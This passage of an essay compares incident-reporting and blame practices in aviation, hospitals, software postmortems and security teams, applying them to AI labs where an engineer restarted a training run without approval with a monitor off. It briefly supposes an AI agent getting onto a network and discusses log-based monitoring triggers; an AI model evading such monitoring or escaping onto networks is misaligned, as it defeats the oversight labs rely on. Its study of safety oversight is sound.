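Air traffic controllers provide the clearest numbers for this type of scheme. In July 2007 *AeroSafety World* quoted a safety official from their union, who said that the FAA's air traffic organisation practised "a blame and punishment culture". It also quoted the organisation's acting head, who insisted that its safety culture was very strong. The FAA then introduced a confidential programme for controllers, modelled on the airlines' schemes. In the previous decade, controllers had sent NASA at most 1,689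 reports a year. In 2010 NASA received 8,474 through the new programme, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures. Some controllers had only switched from reporting to NASA directly, since direct reports dropped to 56 in 2011, but switching can explain at most a fifth of the 2010 total. Officials at NASA's system also said that the reports had become more candid and detailed (Rosenkrans, 2012, *Voluntary Revelations*).

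These agreements can break down. Delta and several other airlines dropped their ASAPs, and the NTSB welcomed Delta's decision to reinstate its program. Employees who report under such an agreement have to trust that it will still protect them in the next dispute between union and management.

Boeing's troubles show that a formal reporting channel achieves little without that trust. The company had several ways to report a safety concern, including one called Speak Up. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress created after the two 737 MAX crashes reported on Boeing's safety culture. It found that employees were unsure which channel to use and doubted that the company would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the management of engineers who certify its aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and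 furloughs. An AI lab could easily have the same weakness, because the managers who receive warnings about a model may also decide who gets promoted.

Report counts are hard to interpret, even when people trust the scheme. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) recorded a fall from 210 reports in January to 146 in June across its members' schemes. It suggested that safety might have improved, that winter weather might have raised the earlier figures, or that fewer people might have been taking part. By the end of the year, the foundation called the decline encouraging but planned to watch for "Reporting Fatigue" (*2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*). US military airlift crews submitted 688 reports in fiscal 2024 and were projected to submit 543 in 2025. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) treats that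 decline as a reason for concern.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study which estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Hitting a bird is seldom the pilot's fault and often leaves a mark on the aircraft, so this figure is weak evidence of how many pilots report their own mistakes.

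### Did accidents fall because of the reports?

A case from the 1970s shows how a report can remove a hazard. One dark night, a controller at Las Vegas was directing a pilot at an assigned altitude of 3,500 feet. The pilot, worried about the mountains, asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. He reported the incident to NASA, which had already received a similar report from another pilot. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. The incident was close to a repeat of Flight 514, but this time the problem was corrected before a crash.

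NASA issued 130 alerts in the first quarter and received 108 replies, and in 70 of those cases someone was taking action. But the FAA's regional directors told Bond in 1979 that the system had given them no significant, useful information they did not already have, and Bond complained that much of its data was nearly a year old. They were defending their own agency, and the Las Vegas case counts against them. Still, their objection is fair for any lab that wants to find problems sooner, because a large database of reports is of limited use if it mostly confirms what managers already know.

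Nobody has shown how many accidents the system prevented. NASA calls the number "unknowable". Reynard thought it reasonable to say that the system had saved lives, but accepted that no one can document an accident that did not happen. Comparing accident rates before and after 1976 would not isolate the system's effect, because other things changed too. After Flight 514, the FAA also required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Crew training, aircraft and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

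Denmark has some data on a narrower outcome. Its reports revealed a problem with private aircraft entering runways without permission, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The authority began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen gives these counts:

| Year | Runway incursions in Danish private aviation |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
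| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

The fall after 2003 is encouraging, and overall reporting stayed fairly steady, so pilots had not simply stopped reporting. But the numbers are small, and 2003 may have been an unusually bad year, or the campaign may have prompted more people to report that year. The campaign also did more than collect reports, as any reporting system would have to do to prevent accidents.

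NASA also runs a confidential close-call system for US railroads with the Federal Railroad Administration, which lets workers report near misses without facing discipline for the events they report. In 2012, evaluators for the rail agency reported that derailments had become less frequent at one pilot site midway through the trial. This is suggestive at best, because a single site can improve for many reasons.

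Safety can also improve without more reporting. An independent study for Eurocontrol found that European air traffic management had improved in every area of safety except incident reporting and data sharing, according to FlightGlobal. Eurocontrol blamed the lack of legal protection in most member states for people who report incidents. The study judged safety partly by compliance with safety requirements rather than by accidents, but it suggests that inspections and better procedures can improve safety considerably even where staff are afraid to report.

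### How far an AI lab resembles an airline

Labs and airlines both run complex systems whose failures have several causes, and both depend on skilled people who see things their managers do not. More than 70% of the reports in NASA's system reveal human error, and Reynard found that most reporters freely admit their own mistakes. AI engineers could presumably explain an unapproved restart just as well as pilots explain a missed altitude.

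The largest difference between aviation and AI labs is who controls the penalty. A US pilot fears losing a licence that the FAA issues, and the FAA can promise the same waiver to every pilot in the country. No agency licenses AI engineers, who fear their managers instead, so a government's promise of leniency would not help much unless it also bound the employer.

Pilots from different airlines fly the same approaches with the same charts, so one report can lead to a correction that protects everybody. AI labs use different training software and change it constantly. A report about a flaw in a widely used tool would interest all of them, but a report about one lab's approval procedure might be useless elsewhere. Labs also compete, so they may refuse to describe a near miss in enough detail for a rival to learn from it.

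Most labs also have no independent body like NASA to receive reports. Wei and Heim argue that this independence matters because people will not volunteer information to a body that might fine them for it, and they suggest separate systems for learning and for punishment. Public databases of AI incidents are independent, but Wei and Heim find that these databases have little support from industry or government and often lack the details needed to learn from an incident.

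An outside recipient would also be too slow for some of the warnings that labs need. A pilot has 10 days to file a report, and NASA's analysts have five working days to screen it. That is fast enough to correct a misleading chart, but far too slow when an AI agent has found a way onto a network and the next run is about to start.

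## What does healthcare show about blame and reported errors?

A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug normally reports it inside the hospital, often to the manager who runs the ward. Hospitals therefore resemble AI labs more closely than NASA's reporting system does, because the organisation that needs the report also decides any penalty. Hospitals are also useful to study because researchers can search patients' records for mistakes that nobody reported.

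### Edmondson's eight hospital units

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, joined a Harvard team that was measuring drug errors in hospitals. She expected well-led units to have fewer of them. Her 1996 paper, summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, opens with a patient who had just had heart surgery and had a bag of lidocaine hanging in place of heparin, a blood thinner. An evening nurse noticed the mistake more than 24 hours after the patient's admission, by which time at least six professionals had shared responsibility for the patient's care. Edmondson wanted to know whether some groups are better than others at catching such errors before they cause harm.

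The study covered eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted preventable injuries and near misses, which were errors that could have injured someone. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Edmondson also sent 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists a questionnaire about leadership and teamwork, based on one for cockpit crews. She received 159 replies.

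The better-led units had more detected errors. Across the eight units, the detected error rate correlated at 0.74 with staff ratings of their nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). The correlations with the quality of working relationships and with the unit's perceived performance were almost the same.

Edmondson checked whether the better managers simply had sicker patients, but the association became slightly stronger when she allowed for severity of illness. She concluded that the well-led units were more willing to reveal their errors. Drug injuries that involved no human error showed no relationship with leadership, which fits her reading. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the questionnaires, observed each unit, interviewed its staff and ranked the eight by how openly they discussed mistakes. His ranking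 also fits her reading, since it matched the error rates closely, with one clear exception. The nurse manager of the most open unit called a "nonpunitive environment" essential. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager had made her feel "on trial".

Edmondson also separated the errors by how the investigators had learned of them:

| Errors | Correlation with manager's coaching | Correlation with manager's direction-setting |
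|---|---|---|
| All detected errors | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Known only from voluntary reports | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Also found by chart review | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The correlation was much weaker for errors that left a trace in the charts. It should have been about as strong for those errors if the well-led units had really made more of them.

But with only eight units, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.95, and chance could easily produce the gap between 0.79 and 0.31. The measures closest to Edmondson's explanation also had weaker correlations with the error rate than the ratings of managers did. The correlation was 0.55 for willingness to report and 0.44 for the belief that the unit does not hold mistakes against people, and neither was statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledged the central difficulty, which is that actual errors are "confounded inextricably"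 with detected ones.

Her study is good evidence that a manager should not rank units by their error counts. It is weaker evidence that a milder manager would hear about more errors, because the managers whom staff rated highly probably did many other things well. Their units also intercepted more errors before they reached the patient, so some of the extra detected errors may reflect vigilance rather than candour.

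Other studies have found the opposite pattern. In the review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute-care hospitals*, four of six studies linked better safety attitudes with fewer medication errors. Several of these relied on nurses' own estimates of how often errors occurred, but one used incident data from hospital units, the kind of data a manager would use. A good safety culture can plausibly reduce errors as well as increase the share that people report.

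Edmondson also found large differences between units of the same hospital. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), she said that openness is a feature of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and depends a lot on particular doctors and nurse managers. One nurse who had made an error said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." If AI labs are similar, the engineer who restarted the training run will care less about the company's policy than about how the head of the team reacted to the last mistake.

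### How much harm goes unreported

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) measured what hospital reporting systems miss. They looked for adverse events, meaning unintended injuries from medical care, among 795 patients who had stayed in three large American hospitals in October 2004. Reviewers, usually nurses or pharmacists, searched each patient's chart for "triggers" such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote. When they found one, they checked whether care had injured the patient, and a doctor had to confirm the finding.

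The chart reviewers found 354 of the 393 adverse events detected, an automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' own reporting systems contained four, or 1%. At one hospital, a team led by doctors also examined all the available information on each patient. The voluntary reporting system there had identified none of the patients who had suffered an adverse event. All three hospitals had invested heavily in safety, so reporting at other hospitals may well be no better.

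Other comparisons give somewhat higher figures. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 systematic review by Hibbert and colleagues, in which voluntary reporting found about 4% of the events that trigger-based review found. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the US health department's inspector general, put the share at 14% for Medicare patients discharged in October 2008.

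None of these figures measures how often people admit their mistakes. Classen and colleagues counted injuries, preventable or not, so many of the unreported events may have involved no error. They also did not count errors that injured nobody, which staff can presumably hide more easily.

The 2012 report gives some idea of how much of the underreporting could be due to fear. Hospital administrators said that staff had not regarded 61% of all harm events as reportable. Another 25% were of kinds that staff commonly reported but had not reported in this case. Staff reported the remaining 14%. If those were also of familiar kinds, staff reported only about 36% of the events they would normally recognise as reportable. Fear may have kept staff from reporting some of the 25%, but it is a less natural explanation for the much larger 61%.

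The inspector general later studied patients discharged in October 2018. Of 266 harm events, hospitals had captured 35% and missed 49%, and the rest were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the omissions to narrow definitions of harm. The 35% is not directly comparable with the earlier 14%, because it also counts events that hospitals found in other ways. Hospitals most often captured events by reviewing medical records (54% of captured events) or monitoring patients in real time (40%).

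TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the reasons hospitals gave for events going unreported. In 46% of cases staff had not considered the event to be harm, often because they saw it as a known complication, and in 20% they could not distinguish it from the patient's illness. Fear of blame isn't on the list, but this is only weak evidence that it played no part, because hospitals are unlikely to tell a federal inspector that their nurses are afraid of their managers. Still, a promise of leniency would not have produced reports of events that staff thought were normal.

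Hospitals also did little with the events they captured. The inspector general had enough information to tell what followed 48 of them. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these and made improvements after 11, so a nurse who expects nothing to happen after a report may be right.

### Do just culture programmes change behaviour?

Many American hospitals measure their safety culture with a staff survey from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). In the 2018 results, non-punitive response to error scored lowest, with 47% of answers positive. By then, hospitals had been trying to reduce blame for well over a decade.

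That year Edwards published a study of whether the effort had worked, which AHRQ PSNet's *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (2018) summarises. Edwards asked hospitals whether they had adopted just culture, the policy of protecting people who make honest mistakes while disciplining those who are reckless, and compared their answers with AHRQ's survey and published quality ratings. Of 270 hospitals, 211 had adopted it. More than half said it had done some good, and 27% saw no apparent effect, according to HealthExec's *'Just Culture' has failed to eliminate 'culture of blame' in hospitals*. But Edwards found no improvement in how punitive staff thought the response to errors was, or in how often they said people reported events.

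Managers may have been too optimistic about their own programmes. Physician's Weekly notes that managers rated their hospitals about 20% higher on non-punitive response to errors than other staff did. Just over half of staff felt that their mistakes were held against them.

Self-reporting was among the three main sources of cases for doctors to review at only 25 of the 270 hospitals (9%), and this was not associated with adopting just culture. The result is discouraging for anyone who expects a new policy to get people to report their own errors.

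This doesn't prove that just culture fails. Hospitals chose whether to adopt it, and those with the worst habits of blame had the most reason to, which could hide a real benefit. Only 59 hospitals had not adopted it, so the comparison group was small. "Adoption" could also range from retraining every manager to adding a flowchart to the personnel manual. AHRQ's 2016 webcast, *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture Results*, presented some apparent successes, but AHRQ chose them because their scores had improved, so they don't show how often such programmes work.

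*From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect from teaching just culture to all 70 head nurses at an 800-bed hospital in Cairo. The head nurses' average score on a test of the subject rose from 61 to 88.5. Among 400 staff nurses, scores for staying silent fell and scores for the frequency and accuracy of error reporting rose, by about 1.5 standard deviations.

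An effect of that size would be remarkable, and I would not expect a lab to repeat it. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed, including the patient safety steps it was taking for its accreditation. The study also measured reporting by questionnaire, not by counting reports. Nurses who know their managers have just attended a course on openness may say they report more, whether or not they do.

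The wider literature does not settle the matter. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published since 2021 on how organisations treat staff involved in an incident. Forty of them measured distress or recovery. Staff with supportive managers and a non-punitive culture were generally less distressed and had fewer problems at work. But only one study examined disclosure, and none followed staff over time to see whether they reported more incidents or near misses. Most of the studies surveyed staff once and relied on their own accounts, so the link with distress may arise because distressed staff judged their managers more harshly.

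A hospital could run a better test by introducing new disciplinary rules in randomly chosen units and leaving the others unchanged for a year. Chart reviewers who did not know which units had changed could then count the errors in every unit and check what share staff had reported. This would combine Edmondson's independent investigators with a change that the researchers controlled, but it would need many more than eight units.

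### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get the sedative Versed for a 75-year-old woman about to have a scan. She typed "VE" into the computerised drug cabinet and selected the top result, vecuronium, which causes paralysis, overriding the cabinet's safeguards to get it. She did not check the label before giving the drug, and the patient died within 12 hours, according to UNT Health Science Center.

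Vaught reported the error promptly, as the hospital required. The hospital dismissed her eight days later, and Tennessee's nursing board eventually took away her licence. Prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of a lesser offence, criminally negligent homicide, and of gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation.

Her conduct is hard to place in a single category. Picking the wrong drug was an honest error, but she also skipped a check that would have caught it. She knowingly overrode a safeguard, but one nurse interviewed for *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024) said clinical care demands overrides "everyday".

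Safety organisations expected the verdict to make nurses hide their mistakes. ECRI's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* called it a travesty of justice that threatened patient safety. Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at an academic hospital between May and July 2022 to find out whether the fear was justified. All eight thought publicity about such cases might affect whether nurses reported errors promptly. Some had faced discipline or threats of it over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet.

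The interviews also contain some evidence of deterrence. One nurse said she would be more cautious about overriding the cabinet. Others had stopped accepting spoken orders from doctors and waited for written ones, even when this delayed treatment. So the case may have prevented some errors, but the delays may also have caused harm.

We can't tell from eight volunteers at one hospital how common these reactions were, and none of this evidence measures how many errors went unreported. Washington State's nursing association had surveyed its members in 2011, after an earlier well-known case. Half felt that an error would be held against them, and almost a third were hesitant to report errors. But without a survey from before that case, we can't tell how much of the hesitation the case caused.

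Nobody appears to have published a count of error reports before and after the Vaught verdict. The closest figures are from Pennsylvania, where hospitals and other facilities submitted 287,997 reports in 2023 (Kepner and Jones, 2024, *Patient Safety Trends in 2023*). The state's total rose in 2024 and again in 2025, which is evidence against a lasting collapse in reporting there. But reporting could still have fallen temporarily in 2022, and totals this large, covering all kinds of incidents, would not reveal a small number of concealed drug errors.

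The Dutch air traffic controllers are better evidence than the Vaught case that prosecution suppresses reporting. Their reports halved after prosecutors took three of them to court, while the Vaught case shows only that some nurses expected prosecution to reduce reporting. In March 2024, Kentucky gave healthcare workers immunity from criminal liability for harm they cause, with exceptions for wilful and malicious acts, although hospitals can still dismiss them. Researchers may eventually be able to test the effect of prosecution by comparing Kentucky's reports with those of neighbouring states.

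### Hand hygiene and accountability

In *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two doctors prominent in the patient safety movement, argued that hospitals had taken blamelessness too far. They accepted that most errors are slips by conscientious people and that blaming them is pointless. But many doctors and nurses still did not clean their hands between patients, although they knew that this spreads infection and hospitals had made it easy to comply. Wachter and Pronovost thought a hospital should punish people who kept ignoring the rule, for example with a short suspension, once it had trained its staff, removed the practical obstacles and checked compliance fairly.

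Sidney Dekker and Nancy Leveson answered criticism of this kind in *The systems approach to medicine* (2015). They argued that people misunderstand the approach when they blame the system whenever something goes wrong, or when they hand people a procedure and expect it to make them safe. Kroll and colleagues would start by assuming that the people who run a system are acting in good faith, but they also complain that organisations undervalue the discipline of following procedures that seem unnecessary, which is close to Wachter and Pronovost's concern.

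Some nursing researchers think safety requires both rules and openness. Hannes Leroy led a survey of 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals. In Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk*, he said that, according to earlier research, a climate of safety requires staff to put safety protocols first and leaders to respond constructively to errors.

I think Wachter and Pronovost are right about hand hygiene, partly because a hospital can enforce it without relying on confessions. An observer can stand in a corridor and see who uses the dispenser. Penalties based on these observations make it worse to be caught but no worse to self-report, so in the reporting model they should not suppress self-reports and might even encourage them. The hospital would lose this advantage if it also disciplined people based on their own incident reports.

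An AI lab could apply the same policy to rules it can check automatically, such as the one requiring approval for a restart. It would first have to make sure an approver answers on Friday evenings.

### From patient charts to training logs

A patient who receives the wrong drug often shows signs of it, and colleagues or relatives may ask questions even if the nurse says nothing. Classen's reviewers could find injuries years later because the charts recorded abnormal results and antidotes. An alignment near miss may leave only a log entry that looks like thousands of others, and the engineer's run may have left even less because the monitor was off. Unreported errors are therefore a bigger problem for a lab than for a hospital, because a hospital has other ways of finding out.

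Labs probably find it even harder than hospitals to recognise harm. Doctors and nurses can mistake an injury for a normal complication, and engineers could similarly mistake an early alignment failure for one of the many odd things that models do during training. Kroll and colleagues give a medical example, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured several patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were so confident in its design that they repeatedly ignored or discounted incidents, and a more lenient disciplinary policy would not have corrected that confidence.

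The penalties differ too. Engineers seem unlikely to be prosecuted for restarting a training run, and they have no licence to lose, so they mostly don't have the fears that the Vaught case raised. A lab can also be lenient more easily after a near miss, because there is no victim and it does not have to explain its decision to a grieving family.

Labs have a large advantage over hospitals because software can search every log a lab keeps, whereas chart review is slow and Classen's team managed 795 patients. A lab could list triggers, such as a disabled monitor, a restart without approval or a connection to an unfamiliar address, and have someone investigate each one. Comparing the results with staff reports would show which teams were not reporting problems, without relying on a questionnaire. The list would mostly catch kinds of failure somebody had already thought of, so the lab would still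 need staff to report unfamiliar ones. The lab would also have to store the logs where the engineers running the models could not turn logging off.

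## What do software and security teams do when someone breaks a rule?

AI labs take many of their working habits from other technology companies, including two conflicting ways of responding to mistakes. Teams that keep online services running mostly treat a mistake as a sign that the system needs fixing. Teams that guard secrets are quicker to suspect misconduct. The engineer who restarted the training run without approval, and with the monitor off, could get either response, depending on which team investigated.

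### How a blameless postmortem works

A postmortem is a written account of an outage or other failure. In a 2012 post, republished on his blog Kitchen Soap (2013), John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy explained why the company did not punish engineers whose actions had contributed to a failure. For the postmortem, he wanted them to describe what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they had assumed, and how they understood the order of events. An engineer who fears a reprimand leaves out those details. Managers then know less about how people really work, and the same failure becomes more likely.

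Allspaw assumes that the action made sense to the engineer at the time, because otherwise the engineer would not have taken it. Investigators therefore try to find out why. He didn't think this excused anyone from responsibility, since the engineers who made the error had to help design the remedy and teach their colleagues about it. Some Etsy staff also reported mistakes without waiting for an investigation. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* describes messages in which people explained their own errors so that others would not repeat them.

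Google has published a more formal version. Google's *Postmortem Culture* sets out the rules, and Google's *Example Postmortem* applies them to an invented outage of a search engine for Shakespeare's works:

1. The team decides in advance which events require a postmortem. Common triggers are long downtime, any loss of data, slow recovery and a failure of monitoring. Anyone with a stake in the event can also ask for one.
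2. The people involved build a timeline. In the example, news of a lost sonnet multiplies traffic by 88 at 14:53, the service starts failing a minute later, and it recovers fully at 16:00. The timeline names the engineers who took each step. At 15:34 it records that somebody's calculation of the extra capacity was wrong by a factor of ten, and it names nobody.
3. They identify the contributing causes. Here, the software leaked a resource whenever someone searched for a word that was not in the index, and suddenly everyone was searching for one. They also list where they "got lucky", a heading that Google intends for near misses.
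4. They agree on actions, such as fixing the leak and rehearsing the response to a similar failure. Each action has one named owner, and most have an entry in the system that tracks bugs.
5. Senior engineers review the draft, and the team then shares it as widely as possible.

A follow-up chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, describes a real case in which Google's engineers were retiring one rack of servers. When part of the process failed, they ran it again. By then the list of machines to erase was empty. The software treated an empty list as having no limit, and within minutes it had wiped every server of that type in the world. Few users noticed, but reinstalling the servers took two days.

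Google contrasts two write-ups of the same incident. The bad one blames an engineer by name, uses the phrase "careless ignorance" and proposes making people less error-prone. The good one focuses on why a single operation could affect so many machines. Three years later, a similar incident did much less damage, and Google credits the fixes made after the first one.

A postmortem like this would suit the engineer's restart well, because it would examine the unreachable approver and the slow monitor. But people usually notice an outage without being told, and the records often show who made the last change, so p in the reporting model is already high. Blamelessness then gives managers a fuller account of an event they already know about. The lab also needs to hear about events it has missed. Google's trigger for monitoring failures would help if the lab applied it to every run with the monitor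 off.

### Does blamelessness make software more reliable?

Google is confident that its postmortems have led to fewer outages, but it offers no figures. It does describe a case from 2014, in which an engineer told a company-wide meeting about a release that had taken down a critical service for four minutes. He received two bonuses from colleagues and applause from an audience that included Google's founders. He had tested the release thoroughly and reversed it at once, so leniency was easier than it would have been for someone who had skipped the tests.

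The best-known data come from surveys about DevOps, in which the same teams write software and keep it running. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed more than 23,000 responses. They adapted a scale from the sociologist Ron Westrum's classification of organisations by how they handle information. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with statements about their team, including that it doesn't punish people who bring bad news and that failure leads to inquiry. Teams with higher scores also reported releasing software faster and more reliably. Google, which now runs the surveys, reported in 2023 that teams with the most open type of culture had 30% higher organisational performance.

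These are correlations between answers the same people gave in the same questionnaire. Members of a successful team may think well of everything about it, and a team with few failures has few occasions to blame anyone. Respondents were volunteers, who probably cared more about DevOps than the average engineer does. The scale also mixes tolerance of bad news with cooperation and openness to new ideas, so a lab can't infer from the result what would happen if it changed only its disciplinary rules. A team that recovers quickly from outages can also still be slow to notice a hidden fault.

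### Why security teams punish more readily

Google writes its postmortems on the assumption that everyone involved had good intentions. A security team can't safely assume this, because an employee who copies confidential files may be planning to sell them. *Going beyond deterrence* (2022) reports that insiders are involved in nearly a third to half of major security breaches. If a lab promised not to blame anyone, an engineer caught stealing files could excuse the theft as a mistake.

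A leak is also hard to undo. Google's engineer reversed his release in four minutes, but a lab can't take back a model's stolen weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. Reporting the theft afterwards still helps, but much less than preventing it. This strengthens the case for deterrence.

Not all breaches are like this. Suppose an engineer accidentally posts a password where outsiders can see it. If she reports it within minutes, the lab can change the password before anyone uses it, but if she spends the weekend worrying about her job instead, an intruder has two days to use it. For mistakes like hers, a security team needs quick self-reports as much as a hospital does.

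### Do sanctions make employees follow security rules?

Researchers have studied this question many times, mostly by asking employees how likely and severe they think punishment would be, and whether they follow the rules. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, by Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, combined 95 papers. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, a table of 53 publications, lists the effect sizes from that analysis for the certainty of detection and the severity of punishment as medium, between 0.30 and 0.50. An earlier conference paper, also called *Seeing the forest and the trees*, emphasized that compliance was only weakly linked to rewards and punishment, and that employees' own attitudes and norms mattered a lot. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because a correlation of 0.3 is respectable in this kind of research but means that differences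 in expected punishment account for only 9% of the differences in compliance.

Across 35 studies published between 2003 and 2018, the pooled correlation with behaviour was 0.29 for the severity of formal sanctions and 0.33 for their certainty. Severity correlated more strongly with behaviour when the conduct was at least partly malicious (0.40) than when it was not (0.24). For certainty, the difference ran slightly the other way and could easily be chance. If the pattern holds in labs, harsh penalties will do more to deter theft than to prevent a tired engineer's lapses, while reliable checks may work on both.

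The underlying data are weak. Of the 53 publications in the table, 49 rely entirely on employees' own answers, often about what they intend to do. People who want to look responsible may say both that punishment is severe and that they would never break a rule. One of the exceptions, a 2021 study by Hensel and Kacprzak, used archival records of employees wasting time online, but it had no control group. After the employer punished some offenders, both punished and unpunished staff changed their behaviour, and the change lasted for the three months until the data ended.

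Sanctions can also backfire. Li and colleagues found in 2010 that the prospect of harsh penalties reduced the intention to comply among employees who already had moderate or strong personal objections to misusing the internet. Many lab engineers presumably have personal objections to unsafe training runs, so a lab should take this possibility seriously. Only two of the 53 publications examined side effects. One found that monitoring reduced loyalty, and the other linked monitoring to more computer abuse. Neither result shows whether sanctions make people stop reporting, which is the lab's main question.

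### What phishing tests show

Phishing emails trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Many companies send their staff simulated ones to see who falls for them, so researchers can observe what people do instead of asking them.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports the most informative of these experiments. Over 15 months, a large company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. It also added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. About a third of the employees clicked on at least one fake, and a quarter of all employees went further, for example by submitting a password.

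As a group, though, the staff were good at detecting phishing. About 10% of the reports on a fake email arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees received the same email, the company would get between 8 and 25 reports, with the first probably within five minutes. In the last five months of the experiment, staff reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, which had sent the company 28,830 emails. Automatic screening handled most of the reports, and people had to decide on only about 1.5 a day. Employees kept reporting throughout the experiment. Those who were told they had been right reported more, although the comparison group included some people who had only ever reported harmless emails.

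Most of these reporters had not fallen for a fake themselves, and self-reports were much rarer. Among employees who fell for a fake and did not see a training page afterwards, only 6% reported the email immediately. Nearly all of them also ticked a box admitting they had followed the link or opened the attachment. The company had assured the researchers that it would not use the data to assess anyone's performance, though its staff may not have known this. Fear may have stopped some people from reporting, but many probably never realised they had been fooled.

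The company could do without most confessions because the same email usually reached many people, and one alert colleague could warn the rest. It still needed confessions to learn whose passwords to change. When only one engineer watches a training run, the person with the most to lose may be the only one who can notice a problem.

Kim, Lee and Kim (2020) tested punishment, which Lain and colleagues did not. *Deterrent effects of punishment and training on insider security threats* reports a field experiment with fake phishing emails, in which punishment effectively stopped the punished employees from falling for phishing again. Trained employees also fell for it much less often than untrained ones. The punishment result supports discipline, although the experiment measured whether employees fell for the emails, not whether they reported them.

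In a laboratory study, CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, compared three responses to a failed test: a brief training message, a compulsory course, and the loss of a performance payment. All three made participants less likely to fall for phishing. The course and the lost payment also raised anxiety and mental workload, and participants thought them less fair. The brief message had none of these drawbacks. Think Digital Partners' *4 in 10 firms punish staff for cybersecurity errors* (2020) reported that punishment also lowered productivity, but in its own summary CREST attributes the fall in performance only to the compulsory course.

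Employers nevertheless often punish people. CREST also surveyed professionals who run security awareness programmes, and over 90% of their organisations used some kind of sanction, including mild ones such as repeating an online course. CREST's *phishing your staff* reports that 63% told the employee's line manager, 42% had issued disciplinary warnings and 15% named and shamed people. Monsanto (2024) writes in *how to address the repeat phishing simulation offender* that some companies dismiss employees who keep failing phishing simulations, or punish a whole group for those failures.

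CREST advises against punishment because frightened employees are unlikely to report attacks quickly, if at all. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also tells organisations not to punish staff who fall for an attack, since this discourages later reports and can make people waste time scrutinising every email. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review, raises the same worry about reprimands. The advice is sensible, and it fits what happened when Dutch prosecutors took air traffic controllers to court. But CREST's experiment measured mistakes, work and wellbeing, not reporting, so it can't confirm that punishment discourages reports.

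There is also some evidence that having no consequences at all can do harm. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) followed 19,341 university employees through 17 fake phishing campaigns. Those who clicked on one fake clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of the gap reflected lasting differences between people, but Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing a training page itself raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Employees who engaged with the page were more likely to repeat the mistake than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suspect that failing without consequences may embolden people.

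Lain and colleagues found something similar. The group that received training pages clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the group that did not. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it made them feel safe. That suggests the extra clicks came from false reassurance rather than a lack of fear. Neither study compared the pages with a penalty, so neither shows that punishment would have worked better. Hydari and colleagues found that pages that explicitly urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the tendency to click again. A lab could try the same approach after an unapproved restart by telling the engineer exactly what to report next time and to whom.

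### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

In November 2016, two hackers told Uber that they had taken data from its systems. They had found a key to its cloud storage in a private code repository and used it to copy records on about 57 million passengers and drivers. Ten days earlier, Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating Uber's security after a smaller breach in 2014.

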